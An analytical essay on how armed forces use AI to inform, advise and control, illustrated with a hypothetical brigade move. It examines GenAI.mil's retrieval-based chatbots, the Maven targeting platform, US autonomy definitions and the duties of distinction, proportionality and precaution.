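# AI in conventional military operations: informing, advising and controlling

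## Three roles for AI: informing, advising and controlling

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as searching regulations, forecasting repairs, finding vehicles in drone video and steering missiles. Decision support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person formally makes the decision, date back to the 1970s, and a few kinds of weapon have selected their own targets for decades. Machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules, has since widened the range of tasks. The US Department of Defense alone is building more than 300 projects that include AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a radio station's account of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog. The auditors surveyed officials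 from ten of these projects, which included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

Suppose that a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers with hundreds of vehicles, has to move sixty kilometres while enemy drones hunt along the roads. Software can inform the staff by sorting drone video, radio intercepts and satellite pictures and marking a map with what it finds, such as a probable drone team in a wood or a damaged bridge. It can advise them as they choose roads, timings and hiding places, by proposing and ranking several routes or suggesting which drone team to strike first. Once the columns are moving, it can control equipment, driving a supply truck or firing a gun at an incoming drone. When software controls equipment, its output directly causes a physical action, whereas a map or a ranked list has no effect until a person acts on it.

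The boundaries between the roles are not sharp. An AI system that maps forty suspected drone teams is informing, but if it also sorts them by danger, it is already advising. If an officer has ten seconds to accept its recommendation, the system comes close to controlling.

Much of control has nothing to do with fighting, such as driving a truck or holding an aircraft steady behind a tanker. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems and their weaknesses, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) judge that automated aerial refuelling raises few ethical or legal problems and that the question is mainly whether the system can do the job, though they add that aircraft flying close together on computed paths can endanger civilian traffic. Other control functions use force. A ship's gun may fire automatically at incoming missiles and at nothing else, and a drone may steer itself for the last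 seconds of its flight towards a vehicle that its pilot chose. These are limited combat functions, meaning uses of force by a machine that people have limited in advance by target type, place, time or purpose. The term is a working category with no legal standing. It distinguishes such systems from weapons that search a wide area for their own targets, and it draws attention to the limits because people make their decisions when they set them.

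### How a headquarters plans

A commander's staff, which has sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other functions, plans by a fixed procedure. In the US Army's version, the staff receives the mission and analyses what the brigade must achieve, by when, with which units and against what enemy. It then drafts several courses of action, or candidate plans. One might send everybody down two roads in a single night, while another might move small groups over two nights. Officers play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, and may discover that the single-night plan causes a traffic jam at a bridge within range of enemy drones. They compare the plans on criteria fixed in advance, the commander picks one or changes it, and the staff writes the orders. Under an army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses one third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below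 for their own planning. This time limit makes anything that drafts or checks a plan faster appealing.

Wood and colleagues use the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd to describe where software fits in this work. Decision support systems mainly help with observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and then with deciding, by producing and ranking options. Informing, advising and controlling follow roughly the same order. Errors in the early stages can do harm because they limit the later decision. If the picture omits a passable forest track, nobody will draft a course of action that uses it, and the commander, though free to choose, will have fewer plans to choose from.

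### The targeting cycle

Striking the drone teams is a procedure of its own, which runs alongside the plan for the move. Staffs prepare some attacks days ahead, against targets they have studied at length. For targets that appear suddenly, US forces teach six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain:

1. Find. A sensor or an analyst detects something that may be a target, say a van from which a small drone has just risen.
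2. Fix. The staff establishes exactly where the van is and what it is.
3. Track. Somebody keeps a sensor on it as it drives off.
4. Target. The staff chooses a weapon, checks for civilians and friendly troops nearby, applies the rules of engagement (the commander's orders on when force is allowed) and takes the case to a person with authority to approve the strike.
5. Engage. A unit carries out the strike.
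6. Assess. Analysts examine the result, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

Image recognition is used mostly in the first three steps, recommendation in the fourth, and control in the fifth. Every step after the second relies on the identification made there. If the van belongs to a baker who was parked beside the real drone team, accurate tracking and a precise missile make his death more likely, unless someone rechecks the identification. If a system has a precision of 90 percent, meaning that 90 percent of its positive identifications are correct, ten of every hundred vans it identifies as targets are the wrong ones, and an approver who passes everything passes those ten too.

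Armed forces know this and have detailed written procedures for choosing targets. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that carelessness can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces a revision of the service's targeting doctrine that adds requirements on limiting harm to civilians. American commanders also insist that AI will not make the final decision, a position summed up in the Task & Purpose headline *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. In the terms used here, they want software that informs and advises. That intent leaves a practical difficulty unresolved. If software triples the number of vans that reach the fourth step in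 an hour and the number of approvers stays the same, each van gets a third of the attention, even though a person still approves every strike.

### Three technologies that fail differently

Computer vision is software that finds and labels objects in images or video. Developers show a network many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Given a new picture, it returns a label and a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a mark appears on the map. The software fails when a scene differs from the training pictures, for example because of snow, camouflage netting, a decoy or an unfamiliar angle. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertise training on more than 800,000 frames of target images, which Wood and colleagues calculate is a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames per second. They are right to question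 the figure, because a count of images is no evidence of reliability unless one also knows which weather, terrain and vehicles the images cover. Their comparison with film is rather unfair, though, as they partly concede, since carefully chosen stills hold far more variety than nine continuous hours of footage.

A large language model, trained on very large amounts of text, answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its typical failure is a fluent false statement that reads just like the true ones around it. It may also replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has different legal force, which in a summary of the rules of engagement could get somebody killed. The German company IntraFind claims that its document assistant, in use with the German armed forces, cannot invent things because it works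 from validated documents. Wood and colleagues reject the claim because a model of this kind produces probable text whatever documents it works from. They also argue that language models have no model of the world at all, which other researchers dispute, but the case against IntraFind does not depend on that argument. Supplying good documents makes errors rarer and gives the reader something to check against, but errors can still occur.

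Classical optimisation is older than either and involves no training. People write down a goal and a set of constraints, and an algorithm searches for the best solution. Say the brigade has 600 vehicles and two roads, of which the northern can pass 60 vehicles an hour and the southern 40. If *n* vehicles go north and *s* go south, the task is to make the time *T* as small as possible subject to

*n* + *s* = 600, *n* ≤ 60*T*, *s* ≤ 40*T*.

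The answer is six hours, with 360 vehicles on the northern road and 240 on the southern, and it is provably the best answer to the problem as written. But if a damaged bridge has halved the northern road's capacity and nobody has updated the model, those 360 vehicles will need twelve hours, and many of them will queue under the drones. A correct model would have shifted traffic south and finished in about eight and a half hours. An algorithm that works correctly can still produce a bad plan if its numbers are wrong or if it is given the wrong goal, since the fastest move may not be the safest. A planner can open this model and find the outdated figure of 60 vehicles an hour, but nobody can check the millions of numbers inside a vision network in the same way.

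Wood and colleagues conclude from differences like these that people should, as far as possible, stop talking about "AI" in such debates and name the kind of system and its use. Even tools for the same job, such as intelligence analysis, can fail in different ways. A face-recognition service may mistake one person for another, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. A program that listens to intercepted radio may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A platform that fuses many sources has the faults of each component as well as those of its own screen design. Evidence about one kind of system may also be of little use in judging another. Knowing that chatbots invent citations hardly helps anyone judge whether a missile's seeker can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Similarly, a good record in repair forecasting does not show that software can reliably nominate people for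 attack.

The paper notes a limit to this argument in a footnote. An intelligence tool and a tool that nominates targets may make the same mistake equally often, but their outputs differ in significance. How dangerous a system is therefore depends on its role as well as its technology. The technology indicates what kind of error to expect, and the role indicates how far an error can get before a person encounters it. Some problems also occur across technologies, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

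### The loop and the weapon

Public debate describes the human role as being in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without a person who can approve its actions or stop them.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the official American definitions, which do not mention the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still track, identify and prioritise possible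 targets, time the shot, and home in on the target in the final phase on its own.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the directive's categories to the loop terms. Semi-autonomous corresponds to in the loop, human-supervised autonomous to on the loop, and fully autonomous to out of the loop. The match is useful but inexact in two ways. First, the directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous, so a missile battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even when an alert officer is ready to stop it. Second, a semi-autonomous weapon may determine when to fire, so the person in the loop has approved a target but perhaps not the moment of firing.

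The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular column of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile sent against that column is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to hit any tank of a certain model that it comes across is autonomous. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous because crews must follow launch procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The category depends on how a weapon is used, so it cannot be determined from the hardware alone.

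The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it also defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons matters more. On a plain reading, it does not cover a driverless supply truck, or software that gives an officer a list of people to attack, however much that list determines who is attacked. For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this need not mean manual control, because a person may exercise that judgment beforehand when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Other states have not adopted these definitions as a common standard, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement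 even in the American debate on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Three duties in law

The law of armed conflict binds states and the people who fight for them, whatever tools they use. Its main written rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the three duties below as law in some form, while disputing details.

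Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. A truck carrying shells to a gun line is a lawful target and one carrying flour to a village is not, but the two may look the same from above.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Two drone operators in the yard of a crowded block of flats are a lawful target in themselves, but killing them with a bomb that would bring down the building would very probably break the rule. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because the two have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are in the building, but a commander still has to judge whether the number is too high.

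Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the facts change. If the staff wants to destroy a bridge that a market crowd uses by day, it should ask whether a strike at night would work as well, and the crew should abort if a bus drives onto the bridge.

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution can each be affected by a different part of a system. A vision model that mislabels trucks can lead a crew to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. An outdated population figure can distort the estimate of civilian harm used to judge proportionality. If a weapon cannot be recalled after launch, its crew has fewer precautions available.

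### Four questions for every case

Systems as unlike as a chatbot and a missile battery need common terms of comparison. Four questions supply them.

1. Who decides? The answer should name a person and the exact thing that person settles: a single strike, a list, a route, or only the limits within which a machine will act later. "A human approves" is too vague to be of use, since the human may be approving an item that software picked out of thousands.

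2. How much time do they have? A planner comparing routes may have hours, and the crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds. The time per decision matters more than the total, so the number of cases waiting in the queue is part of the answer.

3. What can they see of the machine's grounds? An officer may get the original video, a link to the source document or the constraints behind a route. Or the screen may show a label and a score, in which case the officer can agree or disagree but has little to check.

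4. Can they undo a mistake? Staff can correct a wrong paragraph in a briefing if somebody notices it before the commander acts, and they can turn a convoy round, at a cost in fuel and exposure. A strike is final. Noticing comes before undoing, however, and it takes people whose job is to watch how a system behaves in service. In the GAO survey that KJZZ reports, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

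## Answering questions for staff and analysts: GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the US Department of Defense's portal for commercial large language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini and serves roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Its role is to inform. People use it to answer questions, summarise documents and draft text.

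GenAI.mil launched abruptly. According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official news story (Lopez, 2025), a pop-up appeared on office computers, and some employees wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the tool was genuine. Hegseth told everyone to log in and start using it immediately. The tool reminds users to double-check its output.

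Google's newer models followed in April 2026. On 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's Starshield AI, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but a dispute over contract terms, discussed in a later section, kept it off. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work on text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

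Most of that work is ordinary office work. In *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project describes it as routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, though BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* also reports that some service members doubted it could do much more. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, also lists planning and policy among the intended uses of ChatGPT Mil. An error in planning material can have wider consequences than an error in a job description.

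### How many people use it

In June 2026 several outlets put the number of GenAI.mil users at 1.5 million. The figure comes from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who told an audience in Washington on 12 June that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes him. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* instead reports 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil.

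The official written figures are instead cumulative totals, which include people who logged in only once. Two weeks after Michael spoke, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the portal in its first six months. The Department of War's February announcement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, similarly reported one million "unique users". The August figure of 1.7 million, which MeriTalk took from the Grok announcement, is also a cumulative total.

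By late May the portal had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Over five and a half months, that is about 44 prompts per user, or 350,000 prompts a day. The portal therefore could not have averaged much more than 350,000 users a day, even if each sent only one prompt. Use may have grown by June, and Michael may also have been counting other AI tools, but 1.5 million daily users of this portal would have required more than four times that average. The written total is the safer figure. In September a senior official claimed more than two million users in one week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That figure counts weekly users, not daily or total users, and comes from the weeks after ChatGPT arrived.

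### From a question to a cited answer

On its own, a language model answers from patterns in its training data, which may not include the current edition of an army manual. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model passages from chosen documents along with the question. GenAI.mil offers RAG for files that users upload, and in June CDAO began transferring the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to the platform.

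Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), at a Brazilian research institute, describe a RAG system for air force analysts in enough detail to follow a question through it. Take the brigade from the previous section, which has to move its vehicles by night. A staff officer asks how far apart they must drive. Suppose that the manual in force requires 250 metres, and 500 metres wherever enemy drones are attacking vehicles. (The rule is invented, but the settings below are those of the Brazilian system.)

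1. Split. Software cuts each manual into pieces of 1,024 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Neighbouring pieces share 128 tokens, so that a cut is less likely to separate the 250-metre rule from its exception. For diagrams, one program reads the lettering and a small vision model writes a caption, and both go in with the surrounding text.
2. Index. Another model converts every piece into a list of 1,024 numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database keeps the document's title and the page number beside each list.
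3. Find. The question gets a list of numbers too. The software compares the question *q* with each piece *d* by their cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. It keeps the best twenty pieces. A slower model then reads the question together with each of the twenty, which copes better with exact technical terms, and passes on five at most, because language models tend to overlook things in long inputs.
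4. Answer. The language model receives the five passages, the question and an instruction to rely on the passages and cite them. If all goes well, it replies "250 metres, or 500 where drones are attacking vehicles" and gives the page.

### Where the answer goes wrong

The search step ranks passages by their resemblance to the question, regardless of their authority. A paragraph on peacetime convoys on public highways resembles the officer's question closely and may outrank the one with the right rule, in which case the model's answer will accurately restate the wrong rule.

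An outdated manual causes the same trouble but is harder to spot. Last year's edition contains almost the same sentences as this year's, so it gets almost the same score. The Brazilian system discards its stored search results when somebody uploads a new version, but somebody must also remove the old one, which is a large job in a department with hundreds of data sources. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes the forces' supplies, wants a single authoritative source in place of several systems, according to its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts. Removing old versions and consolidating sources probably helps more with this problem than a better model would.

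The model can also make mistakes when it is given the right passages. It may add a claim that none of them supports, such as that drones cannot find a column spaced at 500 metres, and cite a real page for it. Or it may shorten the rule to "250 metres" and leave out the exception. This last error is the worst of the four, because a reader who follows the link will find 250 metres on the page and may stop reading there.

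*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), the launch announcement, claims that RAG and a connection to Google Search "ensure outputs are reliable". This is a slightly weaker form of the IntraFind claim, and it fails for the same reason. The connection to Google may even add errors. BGR reports complaints from service members that the portal mixes web results into its answers by default, so an answer about doctrine may draw on web pages of any quality.

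The portal now has three suppliers, so users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Comparing answers helps users catch invented statements, since three different models will seldom invent the same one. But if all three models draw on the same outdated manual, their answers will match, and the agreement will make the information look more reliable than it is.

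### A test with four analysts

Dantas and colleagues built their system for image analysts, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing what they see with a technical manual. The system runs without an outside connection and accepts both text and images. It retrieves and explains the relevant criteria, and the analyst makes the identification.

In the first part of the pilot, four Brazilian Air Force analysts, each with at least four years' experience, answered ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas with the manual at hand. The system answered the same questions with each of three language models. In the second part, the analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated how taxing the task was.

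Three analysts scored ten out of ten and the fourth scored eight. They took between 15 and 42 minutes, 26.5 on average. The system scored eight in 7.1 minutes with its best all-round model, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The paper's abstract describes this as matching the human score, which is generous, since the analysts averaged 9.5 and eight was their lowest score.

The system's time of 7.1 minutes also needs qualification, because the system had to give only the letter of each answer. When it also had to justify each answer in two to four lines, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, who had the same score. Such a system is preferable to an ordinary chatbot because an analyst can check the grounds for its answers, but it gives no grounds when it answers with letters alone.

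The smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored five out of ten with justifications and seven without. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in a written justification leads the model to a wrong answer consistent with it. That may be true, but the quick mode also removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, and a difference of two questions is weak evidence. With only ten questions, a system that scores eight could have a true success rate anywhere between about 45 and 97 percent.

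The analysts rated the mental demand of the handwritten report at 6 out of 7, so the system could help by reducing it. No analyst has yet used the system in a test, so its effect on that demand is unknown. Dantas and colleagues call their present results descriptive and have designed an experiment with analysts as their next step. The multiple-choice test also did not measure how well the system handles images, the feature that sets it apart.

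Other measurements are scarce. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a NATO symposium paper, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points through several changes of length and format, but gave no scores. When they repeated a conversation about possible military uses on another day, the answers changed for no apparent reason. Their model dates from 2023 and those in the Brazilian test from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

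Officials offer many figures for time saved. Michael says that a report to Congress which used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force credits one of its tools with cutting a reporting process from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and another with cutting a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. None of these figures comes with an error rate. The faster work may be worthwhile even if it contains some mistakes, but judging that requires knowing how many there are.

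### Networks that cut off the best models

All the models on GenAI.mil are approved for Impact Level 5, the highest level for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Secret work has to stay on networks with no connection to the internet. Michael explains that this requires a separate, far more heavily defended cloud built only for the department. Staff therefore can't use a model for secret work if it runs only on its supplier's commercial servers. The supplier must install a copy inside the closed network, officials must approve it, and every update must go through the same process. The department wants to extend GenAI.mil to higher levels, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that OpenAI, Google and other companies already run products at levels 6 and 7. Maven, the targeting platform described in the next section, also uses language models.

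On a ship that has lost its satellite link, or in a headquarters under jamming, the hardware on hand limits which models can run. The Brazilian team used a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, plus working memory. The larger models didn't fit, so the machine spent much of its time moving data between the graphics card and main memory. The 8-billion-parameter model fitted and answered in under three seconds, but it got more questions wrong. Offline users are also limited to models whose makers let others download them. Two of the three models tested came from Chinese companies, and not every armed force would be free to use those.

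An unclassified portal can reveal secrets even if no secret documents are on it. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to public bodies for Broadcom, gives the example of a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. If someone asked it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could combine this information into a list of weak points that appears in none of the documents. Lee has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is real, and rules that classify documents one at a time do not address it.

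### A summary that nobody signs

In the brigade's headquarters, the answer "250 metres" does not stay in the chat window. The officer copies it into a table of planning figures, and a colleague uses the table to work out how many vehicles each road can pass:

vehicles per hour = speed ÷ spacing.

With vehicles spaced 250 metres apart, the northern road, at 15 kilometres an hour, carries 60 vehicles an hour, and the southern road, at 10 kilometres an hour, carries 40. At these capacities, used in the earlier example, the 600 vehicles need six hours. But drones are attacking along both roads, so the correct spacing is 500 metres. That cuts the capacities to 30 and 20 vehicles an hour, and the move takes twelve hours. If the commander counted on six hours of darkness, 300 vehicles will still have to move after sunrise.

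The commander signs the order, but nobody has signed off on the answer about spacing, which the plan now relies on and which appears in the table without its page reference. People made this kind of mistake long before language models, but a captain who looked up the rule herself would have seen the exception on the page, and the colleague could have asked her about it.

Michael's congressional report raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Much of the old 200 hours presumably went on reading, after which several people knew the material. With five hours spent loading papers and tidying a draft, an official still sends the report, but perhaps nobody knows what the papers contain. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the attitude: "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Asked about risks, Michael said that there are guardrails and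 training, and that the rules are much the same as for a web browser. The comparison works for misuse, such as looking up forbidden material, but not for errors, because a browser shows a page that some identifiable person or office wrote, whereas a generated summary has no author who can answer for it.

The usual remedies are source links, spot checks and logs. Links are already common. The Brazilian system cites its manuals, and DefenseScoop reports that ChatGPT Mil's offline search function gives detailed citations. Links work well for catching invented sentences if people click on them. They work less well when an answer drops a caveat, because the reader has to notice what the model left out of the source. Dantas and colleagues plan to add automatic checks that an answer is faithful to the passages it draws on, which could catch some of these cases before a person sees them.

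In a spot check, somebody compares a random sample of summaries with their sources. If 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, a checker who reads 50 has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and needs to read about 150 for a 95 percent chance. Checks on this scale can reveal that a tool is unreliable, but they will rarely catch a single bad summary used in a particular plan. The figures on which a plan depends therefore need to be checked separately.

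A log should keep the question, the passages retrieved, the version of the model and the answer. Johansson and Riihonen found that the same question may get a different answer on another day, so investigators can't rely on asking again to reconstruct an error. With a log, they can also find out who else received the faulty answer. It would also help if staff marked machine-generated figures when they copied them into other documents, though people tend to skip such chores when they are tired.

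All of this takes time, and the US Navy has argued that its forces need to move quickly. Its 2026 *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, as described by The Decoder, adopts the judgement in the Pentagon's wider AI strategy that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not do quite what people intend. The reasoning is that in a long war both sides keep adapting, and the side that learns faster wins. The strategy therefore measures the time from the capture of new data to a military response, with the goal of shortening it. It calls for language models that work aboard warships and with Marine units even when the enemy cuts their communications, and for an "AI War Council" that would pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on data.

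This argument has considerable merit for office work and reference questions. Chatbots make mistakes, but so do tired officers searching thick manuals, and the fastest of the four Brazilian analysts got two questions wrong. Delay would not keep language models out of the workplace either. Michael points out that employees were already using them in private life, and people with an approved tool have less reason to paste documents into an unapproved one.

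But the argument depends on learning, and a force learns only from the errors it notices. An exception left out of a summary is harder to notice than a missile that misses, because someone has to compare the summary with the source to find it. A measure of speed will count the faulty summary as a success because it arrived quickly. So by the Navy's own reasoning, logs and spot checks are part of moving fast. They take a few of the 195 staff hours that Michael says are now saved on each report to Congress.

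## Finding and presenting targets: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and organising strikes on them. It marks possible targets in drone video and satellite pictures, maps them alongside other intelligence, and suggests which unit or aircraft should attack. Unlike GenAI.mil, it advises as well as informs, and its output is only a few steps away from a missile launch. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army developed the system, classes it as a decision support system because soldiers choose the targets and their commanders approve the strikes.

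### From drone video to a program of record

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to apply machine learning to the problem. The effort became known as Project Maven, and in December 2017 it sent its first algorithm to the Middle East for use on video from small ScanEagle drones. Satellites also produce more images than analysts can view. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

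Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, took its place. From 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, which the army sends abroad at short notice, developed the Smart System through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. "Maven" still means the wider programme, including its vision models, while the Smart System is the Palantir platform where soldiers see the results.

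The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that on 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formal programme with stable funding, by the end of September. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, a senior official told Harper (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Some commands also use it to manage transport and supplies.

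### One detection, from picture to strike

Soldiers tested the basic sequence at a base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images, picked out an object and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. They agreed that the object, a decommissioned tank, was a tank, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The current system follows the same sequence with many more inputs.

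Suppose the object is an enemy missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood. A satellite photographs the area, and the picture enters Maven alongside drone video, radar and intercepted signals. A vision model draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst then reviews the picture and accepts or rejects the label. Because all the feeds share one map, she can also check whether radar or an intercept shows anything at the same spot.

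If she accepts the label, she can turn the box into an entry in a targeting workflow with a few clicks, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated publicly in March 2026. Software then lists the aircraft and guns that could reach the launcher and ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer compares the options and chooses one, and the request goes to a commander with authority to approve it. If the commander approves, the chosen unit fires. Analysts then assess the damage from new images and record their findings in the same system. Stanley says that staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

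People therefore make separate decisions about the label, the weapon and the strike. The analyst is best placed to check the evidence for the label, since she can look at the picture. A commander who approves dozens of requests may see little more than an accepted label unless he opens the evidence behind it. The time he has to decide depends on how many requests are waiting and how soon his superiors want the targets struck; the software does not set it.

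Many targets come from lists that planners prepare before a war, not from the vision model's detections. These include barracks, depots and headquarters, which do not move and which intelligence agencies keep records of for years. Planners use those records to prepare the lists. For these sites, the quality of the vision model may hardly matter, but the age of the record matters a great deal.

### What language models add

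People can use computer vision to find objects and language models to ask about them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says that such a language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. CSIS also lists more ordinary tools. One answers questions about uploaded documents, and another helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

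An anonymous official quoted in a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says language models sped up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times as fast, but the official does not say what was timed.

Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions so far, although the contract dispute kept it off GenAI.mil. Accounts of its role differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a ranking determines which points of interest people examine first. The legal drafts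 are more worrying, because a tired lawyer who reads a fluent paragraph calling a strike proportionate may assume that somebody has already weighed the civilian harm.

### What the best-known numbers measure

The most quoted evidence for Maven is Probasco's comparison with the Iraq war. In 2003, the American cell for urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the cell's performance with roughly 20 people. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

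This is good evidence that processing targets now takes far fewer people, but weaker evidence about anything else. Probasco set out to explain how the army built the system and chose not to publish operational details, so she neither defines "performance" nor gives an error rate. The corps judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and it fired its live rounds at practice targets with no civilians living nearby. Satellites and networks also improved over the same twenty years, so the whole gain cannot be credited to Maven.

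Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, but somebody still has to judge each one. If 20 people spent a full hour judging 1,000 recommendations, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

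The figure of 179 data sources, which CSIS repeats, also comes from Manson's book. These sources fed the version of Maven at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, in 2024, and people in the industry say the number has grown. The figure measures how much the system can take in, but as with the three chatbots on GenAI.mil, extra sources help only if they do not all draw on the same outdated record.

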